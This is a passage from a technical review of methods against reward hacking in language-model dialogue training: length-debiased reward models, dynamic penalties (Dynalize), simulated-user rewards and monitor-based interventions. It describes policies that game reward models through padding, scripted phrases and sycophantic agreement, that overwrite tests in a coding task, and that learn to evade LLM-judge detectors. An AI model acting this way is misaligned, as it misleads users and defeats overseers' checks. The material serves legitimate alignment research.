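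In the earlier job-interview example, the length score would ideally account for the padded reply's extra point, and the quality score would be the same for the short and padded replies.

The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and its overall accuracy was about one percentage point lower than an ordinary reward model's. Eight college students compared policies whose replies had similar lengths. They preferred the *ODIN* policies at all three lengths tested, and the margin was wider for longer replies.

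### When the bias is not a straight line

A correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between length and reward, and the real relation can bend. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let a small network find its shape. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
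2. Train a small network $f$ that receives only a reply's length, so that its output $f(\ell)$ correlates as strongly as possible with the reward.
3. Continue training the reward model on the annotators' choices while penalizing $|\rho(r, f(\ell))|$. The reward model and the network take turns, eight steps each, so that the network keeps up with any bias that remains.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A constant penalty per token would fit this badly. If the bias adds one point between 20 and 100 tokens and nothing after that, a penalty that cancels it would wrongly subtract another point between 100 and 180 tokens.

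Reward models trained on human choices are usually more accurate when the annotators chose the longer reply, so a smaller gap between the two columns below suggests less length bias. The first two rows use OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations, and the others use Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Reward model | Accuracy when annotators chose the longer reply | When they chose the shorter |
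|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (OpenAssistant) | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| *ODIN* (OpenAssistant) | 82.4% | 45.4% |
| Ordinary (Anthropic) | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| *ODIN* (Anthropic) | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM (Anthropic) | 73.6% | 65.7% |

*ODIN* still had a gap of 37 points on OpenAssistant, although its quality score hardly correlated with length. This is possibly because the correlation covers replies to different prompts, while annotators compare two replies to the same prompt. Suppose replies of 50 and 100 words to one question score 2 and 3, and replies of 150 and 200 words to another score 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation across all four is zero, yet the longer reply scores one point higher for each question. FiMi-RM also measures correlation across a batch, so it could miss the same pattern.

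Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs of replies, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of labels. GPT-4 compared the trained models' replies with the Qwen model's earlier ones, with a statistical correction for GPT-4's bias toward longer replies. The model trained with FiMi-RM won 62.2% of these comparisons, with replies averaging 174 tokens. The model trained with *ODIN* won 58.9% with an average of 244 tokens, and the one trained with the ordinary reward model won 58.6% with 254.

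### Penalizing any feature with a name

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, extend the idea to any feature that a developer can label. They sort replies into groups by the feature, for example by length or by whether a phrase is present, and penalize the reward model when the groups' scores differ:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

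$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in group $m$. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in the average.

Their test with a stock phrase comes closest to scripted content in dialogue. They added "Yes, you are right." to the better reply in 80% of training pairs and to the worse reply in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 replies to each test question and counted the questions for which all 50 contained the phrase.

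| Reward model | Questions with the phrase in all 50 replies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Penalty across all replies | 62.6% |
| Separate penalties for better and worse replies | 19.8% |

A calculation suggests why separating the replies helped. A perfect reward model would give every better reply 1 and every worse reply 0. Replies with the phrase would average 0.8 and replies without it 0.2, only because the phrase usually accompanied the better reply. The penalty across all replies would punish the model for this difference. Among better replies alone, the average would be 1 with or without the phrase, so the separate penalties would leave the model unchanged.

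The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a policy that used "Yes, you are right" in 49 of 50 replies would count as not using it. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a test of sycophancy, but it measures a verbal habit better than it measures flattery, because the user in their prompts always suggests the correct answer and the phrase is therefore true.

The same problem affects length when longer replies are better, because forcing the correlation to zero would remove some of that quality from the score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Even separate penalties can reduce accuracy. In a test on film reviews, such penalties cut the measured bias toward reviews that mentioned music from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on those reviews also fell, from 74% to 56%.

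### Training on mismatched replies

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to remove biases without specifying them in advance. They assumed that an unwanted feature, such as length, bold type or a stock opening, can be detected from the replies alone. They then added pairs to the training data in which some replies belong to other prompts.

Suppose a question about a hospital bill has one better and one worse reply. The program takes two replies from each of two other prompts, such as one about a recipe and one about a job interview. Pairing the two original replies with these four gives eight new examples, and the original reply is labeled the winner in each, even if it was the worse one. Pairing the four borrowed replies with each other gives six more examples, all labeled as ties. A stock opening appears equally often in the winning and losing replies of these new pairs, so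 learning to reward it doesn't help the reward model predict the labels.

The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on the expanded data, then used its labels to train a policy. The policy won 52.5% of length-corrected comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for an ordinary reward model and 48.3% for *ODIN*. Its replies were 29% shorter than those from ordinary training. However, the repaired reward model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

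Liu and colleagues argue that the new pairs eliminate the influence of such features, but the method seems only to dilute it, because the original pairs remain in the data and a stock opening can still predict the winner there. They tested the method by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning replies in the training data. When they inserted the phrase at random into new replies, the reward model trained with the new pairs selected replies containing it less often than the ordinary model did.

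For a dialogue agent, the mismatched pairs have the useful side effect of penalizing scripted content, or something close to it, because a reply that would suit any conversation loses to one written for this conversation. But the rule is wrong when reuse is legitimate. If two clients both mention suicide, the approved crisis wording from one conversation would be correct in the other, but the program would label it the loser.

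### The bias that nobody expected

All these repairs depend on a guess about the bias. *ODIN* and FiMi-RM assume the bias is length, while *Beyond Reward Hacking* needs someone to name the feature. Shen and colleagues assume a small model with blurred input can learn the bias, and *RRM* assumes the bias doesn't depend on the prompt.

Removing a length bias would have changed little for Meta's chatbot, which learned to say goodbye to get heart reactions, because its reward model almost ignored length. Grouping replies by the word "bye" might have worked, but only after someone had noticed the goodbyes. Mismatched pairs could have weakened the link between goodbyes and reward even if no one had noticed it. They would do little against a policy that agrees with whatever the user believes, or one that fills a template with a noun from the message, because both adapt to the prompt. Retraining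 the reward model on hacks found during training avoids having to guess what the policy will exploit, but it can only correct a hack after the policy has found it.

The evidence for FiMi-RM and *RRM* also comes from less demanding tests than a long run of reinforcement learning. Both papers used their reward models to pick the best of several replies or to label a fixed set of pairs. A policy that generates new replies at every step has many more chances to exploit a weakness in the reward model.

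### Crediting single utterances

Another approach is to change what the reward model learns to score. In the agents that Yu and colleagues trained for persuasion and negotiation, the reward model learned from credit that GPT-4o assigned to each utterance after reading the whole conversation:

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

$G$ is how well the agent reached its goal, from 0 to 10, and $A_t$ is the credit for utterance $t$, from 0 to 1. If a conversation scores 8, a decisive offer with a credit of 1 gets a reward of 8, and small talk with a credit of 0 gets a reward of 0.

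The team compared this direct credit with three other rules on SOTOPIA's hard tasks. An agent trained only by imitation scored 6.76.

| How the utterances share the credit | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Uniform: every utterance gets the full score | 5.61 |
| Singular: one utterance gets it all | 6.64 |
| Scaled: the shares add up to the full score | 6.74 |
| Direct: the judge credits each utterance separately | 7.21 |

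The agent trained with uniform credit scored more than a point lower than the one trained by imitation. A reward model trained on uniform labels learns to predict how the conversation will end. That outcome may depend mostly on what has already happened, so the model gives the policy little guidance about the next utterance. This is the same shared-credit problem, in a system that trains on one reply at a time.

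The full method averages rewards for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. It raised the goal score to 7.81. The choice of three equally weighted rewards may have been partly luck. Doubling the weight of any one of them lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding a fourth reward for believability lowered it to 6.30, below the score from imitation.

To check for hacking, Yu and colleagues tested the agents with five partners.

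| Partner | Imitation | Goal reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained agent | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The agent that learned from the goal reward alone did worse than imitation with two partners, so some of its gain depended on the partner. The full method beat imitation with every partner, though by only 0.17 with Claude. It also beat imitation by at least 0.86 with each of five judges. These comparisons are good tests for tricks that work on only one partner or judge, but all five judges are language models and may share a bias, for example toward length.

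The agent's utterances averaged 37 words after imitation, 52 with the goal reward and 77 with the full method. Yu and colleagues read this increase as a sign of richer conversation, because the failure they were checking for was short, templated replies. The length shortcut would also make utterances longer, and only a comparison at equal length could separate the two explanations.

The human evaluation was too small to show whether the two extra rewards helped. They raised the average human score only from 5.80 to 5.89, with 28 conversations rated per method. If ratings have a standard deviation of about two points between conversations, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.5. The human result is therefore compatible with no improvement and with the 0.60 gain in GPT-4o's ratings. The agent's human-rated gain of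 0.48 over the older method is also within one standard error of zero.

The human ratings therefore can't show that the two extra rewards made conversations better. The evidence for direct credit is stronger, because the gap between 5.61 and 7.21 is large and the training differed only in how credit was shared. But that comparison relies on GPT-4o, which also supplied the labels.

Agents also kept secrets less well with the extra rewards. On a scale from −10 (leaked critical secrets) to 0 (revealed none), the average across all tasks fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 with the full method. An agent rewarded for gaining knowledge and building a relationship may share too much in return.

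### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, dispense with the learned reward model. They train an agent for emotional support by having it talk to DeepSeek-V3, which plays a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score $e$ from 0 to 100. The reward for a conversation of $T$ turns is

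$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

The conversation stops after ten turns at most, or earlier if the user's mood falls to zero.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model initially scored 13.3 out of 100 on a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user. Training with PPO raised its score to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended in failure fell from 76% to 9%. On everyday small talk, which the training scenarios didn't cover, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

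DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit its weaknesses would also do well on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because the simulator derives it through explicit reasoning steps. Those steps make the score easier to inspect, but no outside fact confirms it, in the way a company's records can confirm a refund.

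Agents that wrote out their thoughts before each reply performed best. Without that step, agents tended to use generic comfort such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". They still scored 61.7 with PPO and 68.3 with GRPO, so the simulator apparently gave considerable credit for scripted content. Private reasoning reduced the habit without any change to how replies were rewarded.

The team argues that the agents didn't rely on length, because the best agent's output was at first shorter than that of the version without reasoning and grew only after the emotion score was high. This is weak evidence against padding, since an agent can learn useful behavior first and pad later. The team also used extra training objectives meant to control verbosity, so any restraint in length may not be due to the reward alone.

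Pleasing the simulated user can also conflict with helping. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the agent to agree. Gently questioning that belief may lower the emotion score, even if a friend would do the same.

Making the simulator stricter and more reserved didn't help. The agent that wrote out its thoughts reached 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the one that didn't reached only 19.8. Agents trained with the easier simulator did better even when tested on the stricter one. The stricter simulator may have rewarded early attempts too rarely for the agents to learn from them.

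### Written criteria

A rubric replaces a reward model's hidden preferences with criteria that anyone can read. Developers can see that a rubric gives no weight to correctness, but they can't see directly that a reward model favors the word "bye". The criteria can still be wrong or incomplete, and most of the rubric weight that Mahmoud and colleagues counted rewards including content, which allows padding and disclaimers. The policies that claimed to meet every criterion exploited how the judge read the rubric, and better criteria alone might not fix that.

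Adding criteria isn't necessarily safer, as the drop to 6.30 with believability showed. Randomly hiding some criteria during training has limits too. If the rubric score is a simple sum and each item is equally likely to be hidden, every item's average reward shrinks by the same proportion, so a false claim that satisfies the judge on all items would still increase the average reward.

Developers can keep some criteria out of training and use them only for testing. Suppose a customer service rubric has ten items, and the developer trains on eight and holds out two, such as whether the agent stated the refund deadline correctly. If the score on the eight rises while the score on the two stalls, the policy may be learning to satisfy the trained items without getting better at customer service. The same judge shouldn't score both sets, because a policy that can fool it on eight items can probably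 fool it on the other two.

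## Penalties discovered and added during training

Hand-written penalties and repaired reward models cover only the shortcuts someone has thought of. Few developers would guess that a policy rewarded for good short stories would put the word "galactic" in almost all of them. Even a developer who knows a scorer's flaws can't tell which ones a policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained against scorers with planted biases. The policies exploited biases toward certain words and toward self-praise on both datasets. In two other settings they never exploited the planted bias, possibly because they so rarely produced the rewarded behavior by chance. In the runs where hacking did occur, it began at widely varying points in training.

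The alternative is to watch the training run and write a penalty whenever a new hack appears. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says an earlier system, DR Tulu, did this for rubrics by adding negative rules as its policy learned new hacks. Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, applies the idea to reward models trained on human preferences.

### How Dynalize works

Dynalize keeps the reward model and subtracts half a point for each penalty that a reply triggers:

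$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the buffer, which lists the penalties in force at training step $t$. The value of $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds behavior $j$ in the reply and 0 otherwise.

A large language model, GLM 5.2, writes the penalties. Every five steps, this "proposer" receives 32 of the 512 replies from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups, along with their scores and whether each reply beat its group's average. It looks for flaws in the above-average replies, because training is about to make those flaws more common. Each proposal has a title and a short description, and the proposer must find examples in at least two groups. A second pass discards proposals that repeat an existing penalty, and at most one new penalty enters the buffer each time. A penalty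 leaves the buffer when none of the sampled replies triggers it.

A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is the judge and checks every reply against the whole list in one pass. The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

A reply with one penalized habit earns as much as a reply with none if the reward model scores it 0.5 higher before the half-point penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a prediction that annotators would choose it 62% of the time. With three habits, the gap must be 1.5 points, which corresponds to 82%. A reply can therefore keep a habit if it is much better in other ways.

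### Better benchmark scores with a lower reward

Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling and short stories. For each task, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, once with the reward model alone and once with Dynalize. The counselling reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the story reward model on readers' preferences. MindEval scores counselling from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

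| | Counselling: reward model alone | Counselling: Dynalize | Stories: reward model alone | Stories: Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Final benchmark score | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the reward model gave the higher average score to the policy that did worse on the benchmark. For stories, the gap was 1.26 points, which corresponds to a predicted chance of about 78% that readers would choose the worse policy's story.

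Stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint would recover nearly three quarters of the difference between the final scores in each task. But a developer would need to run a trustworthy benchmark on many checkpoints to find the best one, and Dynalize still reached a higher peak score.

About half of the counselling gain comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural wording and the absence of repeated phrases and templates. Late in training, Dynalize averaged 3.66 on this criterion, compared with 2.52 for the reward model alone. The gap was smaller on clinical accuracy and competence, where Dynalize averaged 3.73 and the reward model alone averaged 3.54. The counsellor became much less formulaic and perhaps slightly more competent.

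### The habits it found

The proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The table shows some of them, with the step at which each entered the buffer.

| Counselling | Stories |
|---|---|
| Crediting clients with an insight they haven't expressed (5) | Running far beyond the natural ending (25, again at 45) |
| Asking two or more questions at once (37) | Raising the stakes to a cosmic scale (40) |
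| Opening with filler such as "Okay, so" (47) | Repeating a line from the prompt as a refrain (90) |
| Offering a menu of options (97) | Converting a skeptic within one scene (95) |
| Putting dashes between nearly all clauses (152) | Inserting fake logs and documents (175) |

Under the reward model alone, the "Okay" opening spread to about 60% of replies. With Dynalize, it spread in the same way at first, but stopped spreading when a penalty that explicitly covered it entered the buffer. The timing is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

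By the end of ordinary training, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

Repeated patterns also spread to the policy's private reasoning before each story, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the share of reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. The policy continues from its reasoning when it writes the story, so a pattern in the reasoning can affect the story even if it receives no reward directly.

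At least 12 of the 20 counselling penalties target added length. To that extent, Dynalize works as a length penalty, but it penalizes particular kinds of padding. It penalizes a useful paragraph only if the paragraph matches a description in the buffer, so it avoids some of the problems of a fixed penalty per word.

The proposer's instructions helped it find some of these habits by listing length inflation, stacked questions, formulaic openers and closers, and templated structure as typical hacks. Skeptics who change their minds within a scene were not on that list, so they are better evidence of discovery than stacked questions are.

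Finding a habit early matters because group comparison can't remove a phrase that every reply contains. When 60% of replies open with "Okay", almost every group of 16 includes some that don't. If 99% of stories contained "galactic", the word would appear in all 16 stories in about 85% of groups, and a penalty for it would have no effect in those groups. None of the 15 penalties is specifically for that word, although the one against cosmic stakes may discourage the theme.

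### A simulated patient and a retrained reward model

Dynalize still helped in multi-turn training, even though the reward model could see repetition across replies. Baldo and colleagues had DeepSeek 4.1 Flash play the patient while the counsellor wrote up to four replies. Under the reward model alone, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Adding Dynalize kept the scores high.

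The multi-turn run produced 13 penalties, some for habits also on the single-turn list, such as stacked questions and menus of options. Another, for the scripted closing "Anything else you'd like to go over before we wrap?", has no counterpart on that list.

This version applies each penalty at most once per conversation, however many replies trigger it. Suppose that stacking questions raises a reply's score by 0.3 and triggers a penalty of 0.5. Doing it in one reply out of four raises the conversation's average by 0.075, and doing it in all four raises the average by 0.3, but the penalty is 0.5 either way. The first use therefore lowers the conversation's reward, but each further use raises it. A smaller penalty for each reply would remove the incentive to repeat the habit.

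The second test was to repair the reward model with the hacks that Dynalize had found. Baldo and colleagues built new comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and was in the top quarter of reward-model scores, while the other triggered at least one penalty. They added the roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained the reward model again.

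Accuracy on test comparisons rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new reward model alone still hacked it, and MindEval rose and then fell as before. Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone.

The Dynalize run with the new reward model produced 15 penalties. Baldo and colleagues call them mostly different from the first set, but at least five closely match earlier ones. Two are for stacking questions, two for restating what the client said, and one for lecturing on clinical evidence. The lists don't record how common each habit was, so retraining may have made the old habits rarer without removing them.

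One of the new hacks was a curt farewell, such as "Night." or "Talk soon.", with no warmth or reference to what the client had said. Most of the habits rejected in the new pairs add length, so the repair may have replaced the reward model's bias toward long replies with a bias toward short ones.

### What three judges can settle

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient in MindEval and scored the conversations. The penalties might therefore have trained the counsellor to score well with GLM without otherwise improving it. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models score the same conversations. The table shows averages from late in training.

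| Judge | Reward model alone | Dynalize | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 0.45 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.59 | 4.05 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.40 | 4.04 | 0.64 |

The counselling gain doesn't depend on using GLM as the scorer. It could still depend on GLM playing the patient, because all three judges read the same transcripts. The check also didn't cover the stories, for which GLM wrote the penalties and did all the scoring.

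Agreement among language models is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that policies that learned to evade one judge also lowered the accuracy of three judges they had never trained against.

Psychologists supplied the preferences on which the reward was based, but none compared the counsellor agents after training. Baldo and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate replies on a shared rubric, so a blind choice between two conversations might be a better test than a score.

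Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the counselling experiment because its 10,000 training conversations and reward model are private. Baldo and several colleagues work at Sword Health, a health company, and there are good reasons to keep patients' conversations private. The story experiment is easier to check because its prompts and reward model are public. Each comparison also uses only one run of each method, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

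### Delay, cost and evasion

Dynalize can't penalize a habit before the policy shows it, as Baldo and colleagues acknowledge. The sample size adds to the delay. Suppose a habit appears at random in some share of replies and the proposer always notices it. The following table gives the chance that one sample of 32 replies shows the habit in two different groups, as the rules require.

| Share of replies with the habit | Chance of enough evidence |
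|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 84% |

The proposer runs again five steps later, so it would probably soon catch a habit that appears in 5% of replies. It could miss a rare but dangerous habit, such as wrong medication advice in one reply out of a thousand, for the whole training run.

Checking every reply also takes a lot of compute. The judge has the same number of parameters as the policy and processes 512 replies per step, or about 100,000 over the run. The proposer is larger but runs only about 40 times.

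The judge is given only one reply and its conversation, so it penalizes every opening "Okay", even when few other replies still start that way. Losing an occasional "Okay" hardly matters, but a similar penalty could do harm if the proposer flagged approved crisis wording as a template. At least in a medical setting, a developer should read new penalties before they take effect.

The policy could also learn to pass the judge's check while keeping the habit. The drop from more than four habits per reply to fewer than two doesn't rule this out, because the same judge counted them. MindEval and a search for the word "Okay" are harder to game because neither uses that judge.

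Five of the 20 penalties target unrequested explanations of symptoms or of how techniques work, and they entered the buffer between steps 25 and 177. Either the policy kept finding variants that the existing penalties missed, or the check for duplicates failed. If the check failed, a reply could lose up to 2.5 points for one short lecture, far more than Baldo and colleagues intended for a single habit.

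One sample reply from the end of training also opens with "Got it", which would be an easy substitute for "Okay", though this is only one example.

### Penalizing flagged replies or dropping them

When a detector flags a reply, the training program can penalize the reply or drop it from the comparison within its group. Wong and colleagues studied this choice in experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. An earlier paper on the project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR 2026), introduced two of the settings, a medical chat and a coding task in which the model can overwrite the tests.

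In the medical chat, each patient's question ends with a suggested answer, which is wrong half the time. One patient asks which everyday habits damage teeth and then suggests that smoking protects the gums. A reply earns 1 point if it matches a physician's answer, 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient, and 0 otherwise. The half point imitates a scorer biased toward agreement.

The model learned to agree with wrong suggestions. It also said "You're absolutely right" more often, reassured patients before answering them, and overstated how serious their problems were, although none of this earned any reward. Scripted content can apparently increase along with the behavior that earns the reward.

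Suppose a group contains one correct reply, two that agree with a wrong suggestion and one that is wrong in some other way. The detector flags the two agreeing replies, and the penalty is 1 point. These are the advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

| Reply | Reward | No detector | Flagged replies penalized | Flagged replies dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
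| Agrees with patient (two replies) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | none |
| Wrong in another way | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The penalty discourages agreement, while dropping flagged replies only stops the policy from learning from them. The penalty therefore does more harm when the detector makes a mistake. If the detector flags only the correct reply, dropping it loses a useful example, but the penalty lowers its reward to 0 and its advantage to −0.25, so the policy learns to avoid the right answer.

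The ICLR paper reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The later study, which used ten runs per condition, concluded that no method completely removed hacking without some loss of performance. In the coding task, small penalties failed to stop the hacking. Penalties proportional to the detector's score, at double the usual weight, made 40% of runs degenerate, with the model giving almost no correct answers. Dropping helped when the detector was a probe that reads the model's internal activations, but not when it was an LLM judge.

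The kind of errors a detector made mattered more than its accuracy measured before training. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors with similar or higher accuracy, because a policy can learn which phrases make an LLM judge miss a hack but can't exploit random errors in the same way.

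Random errors still do harm if there are enough of them. In the coding task, a working solution earns 3 points, and so does a successful hack. A flagged reply loses 3 points. If the detector is wrong with probability $e$ and the model solves a problem honestly with probability $s$, honest work pays more on average when

$$3s - 3e > 3e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < \frac{s}{2}$$

The left side is the reward for solving the problem minus the reward lost to false alarms, and the right side is the reward from hacks that escape detection. When hacking began to rise sharply, the model was solving about 35% of problems, so the detector's error rate had to be below 17.5%. A detector with 90% accuracy meets this condition, but one with 70% accuracy doesn't. The formula also suggests that a less accurate detector would be enough for a policy that succeeds more often. In the experiments, easier problems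 reduced the number of runs with hacking from all ten to six, even without a detector.

In the medical chat, a penalty from the basic probe didn't reduce sycophancy. The probe caught only 18% of sycophantic replies in a test. Wong and colleagues lowered its threshold so that it caught 75%, which raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 48% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 61%. They also used easier questions and dropped flagged replies instead of penalizing them. A penalty at the new threshold would have punished almost half of the acceptable replies. The three changes together cut the rate of sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector, while performance fell by 1.2 points.

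An LLM judge, also used with a lower threshold and easier questions, cut sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. The replies it flagged were penalized rather than dropped, so dropping isn't always better.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) also supports using penalties, based on a coding task where a program can detect the hacks. Flat penalties held hacking below 20% while the true reward continued to improve, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. It worked even better to remove hacks from the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, which held hacking near zero throughout. A dialogue developer could remove replies with stock openings from the imitation data, but only for openings that are already known.

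Dropping replies is much less practical when the habits are as common as they were in the counselling experiment. By the end of training on the reward model alone, more than nine in ten replies had at least one of the 20 habits, so dropping every flagged reply would have left the policy with almost nothing to learn from.
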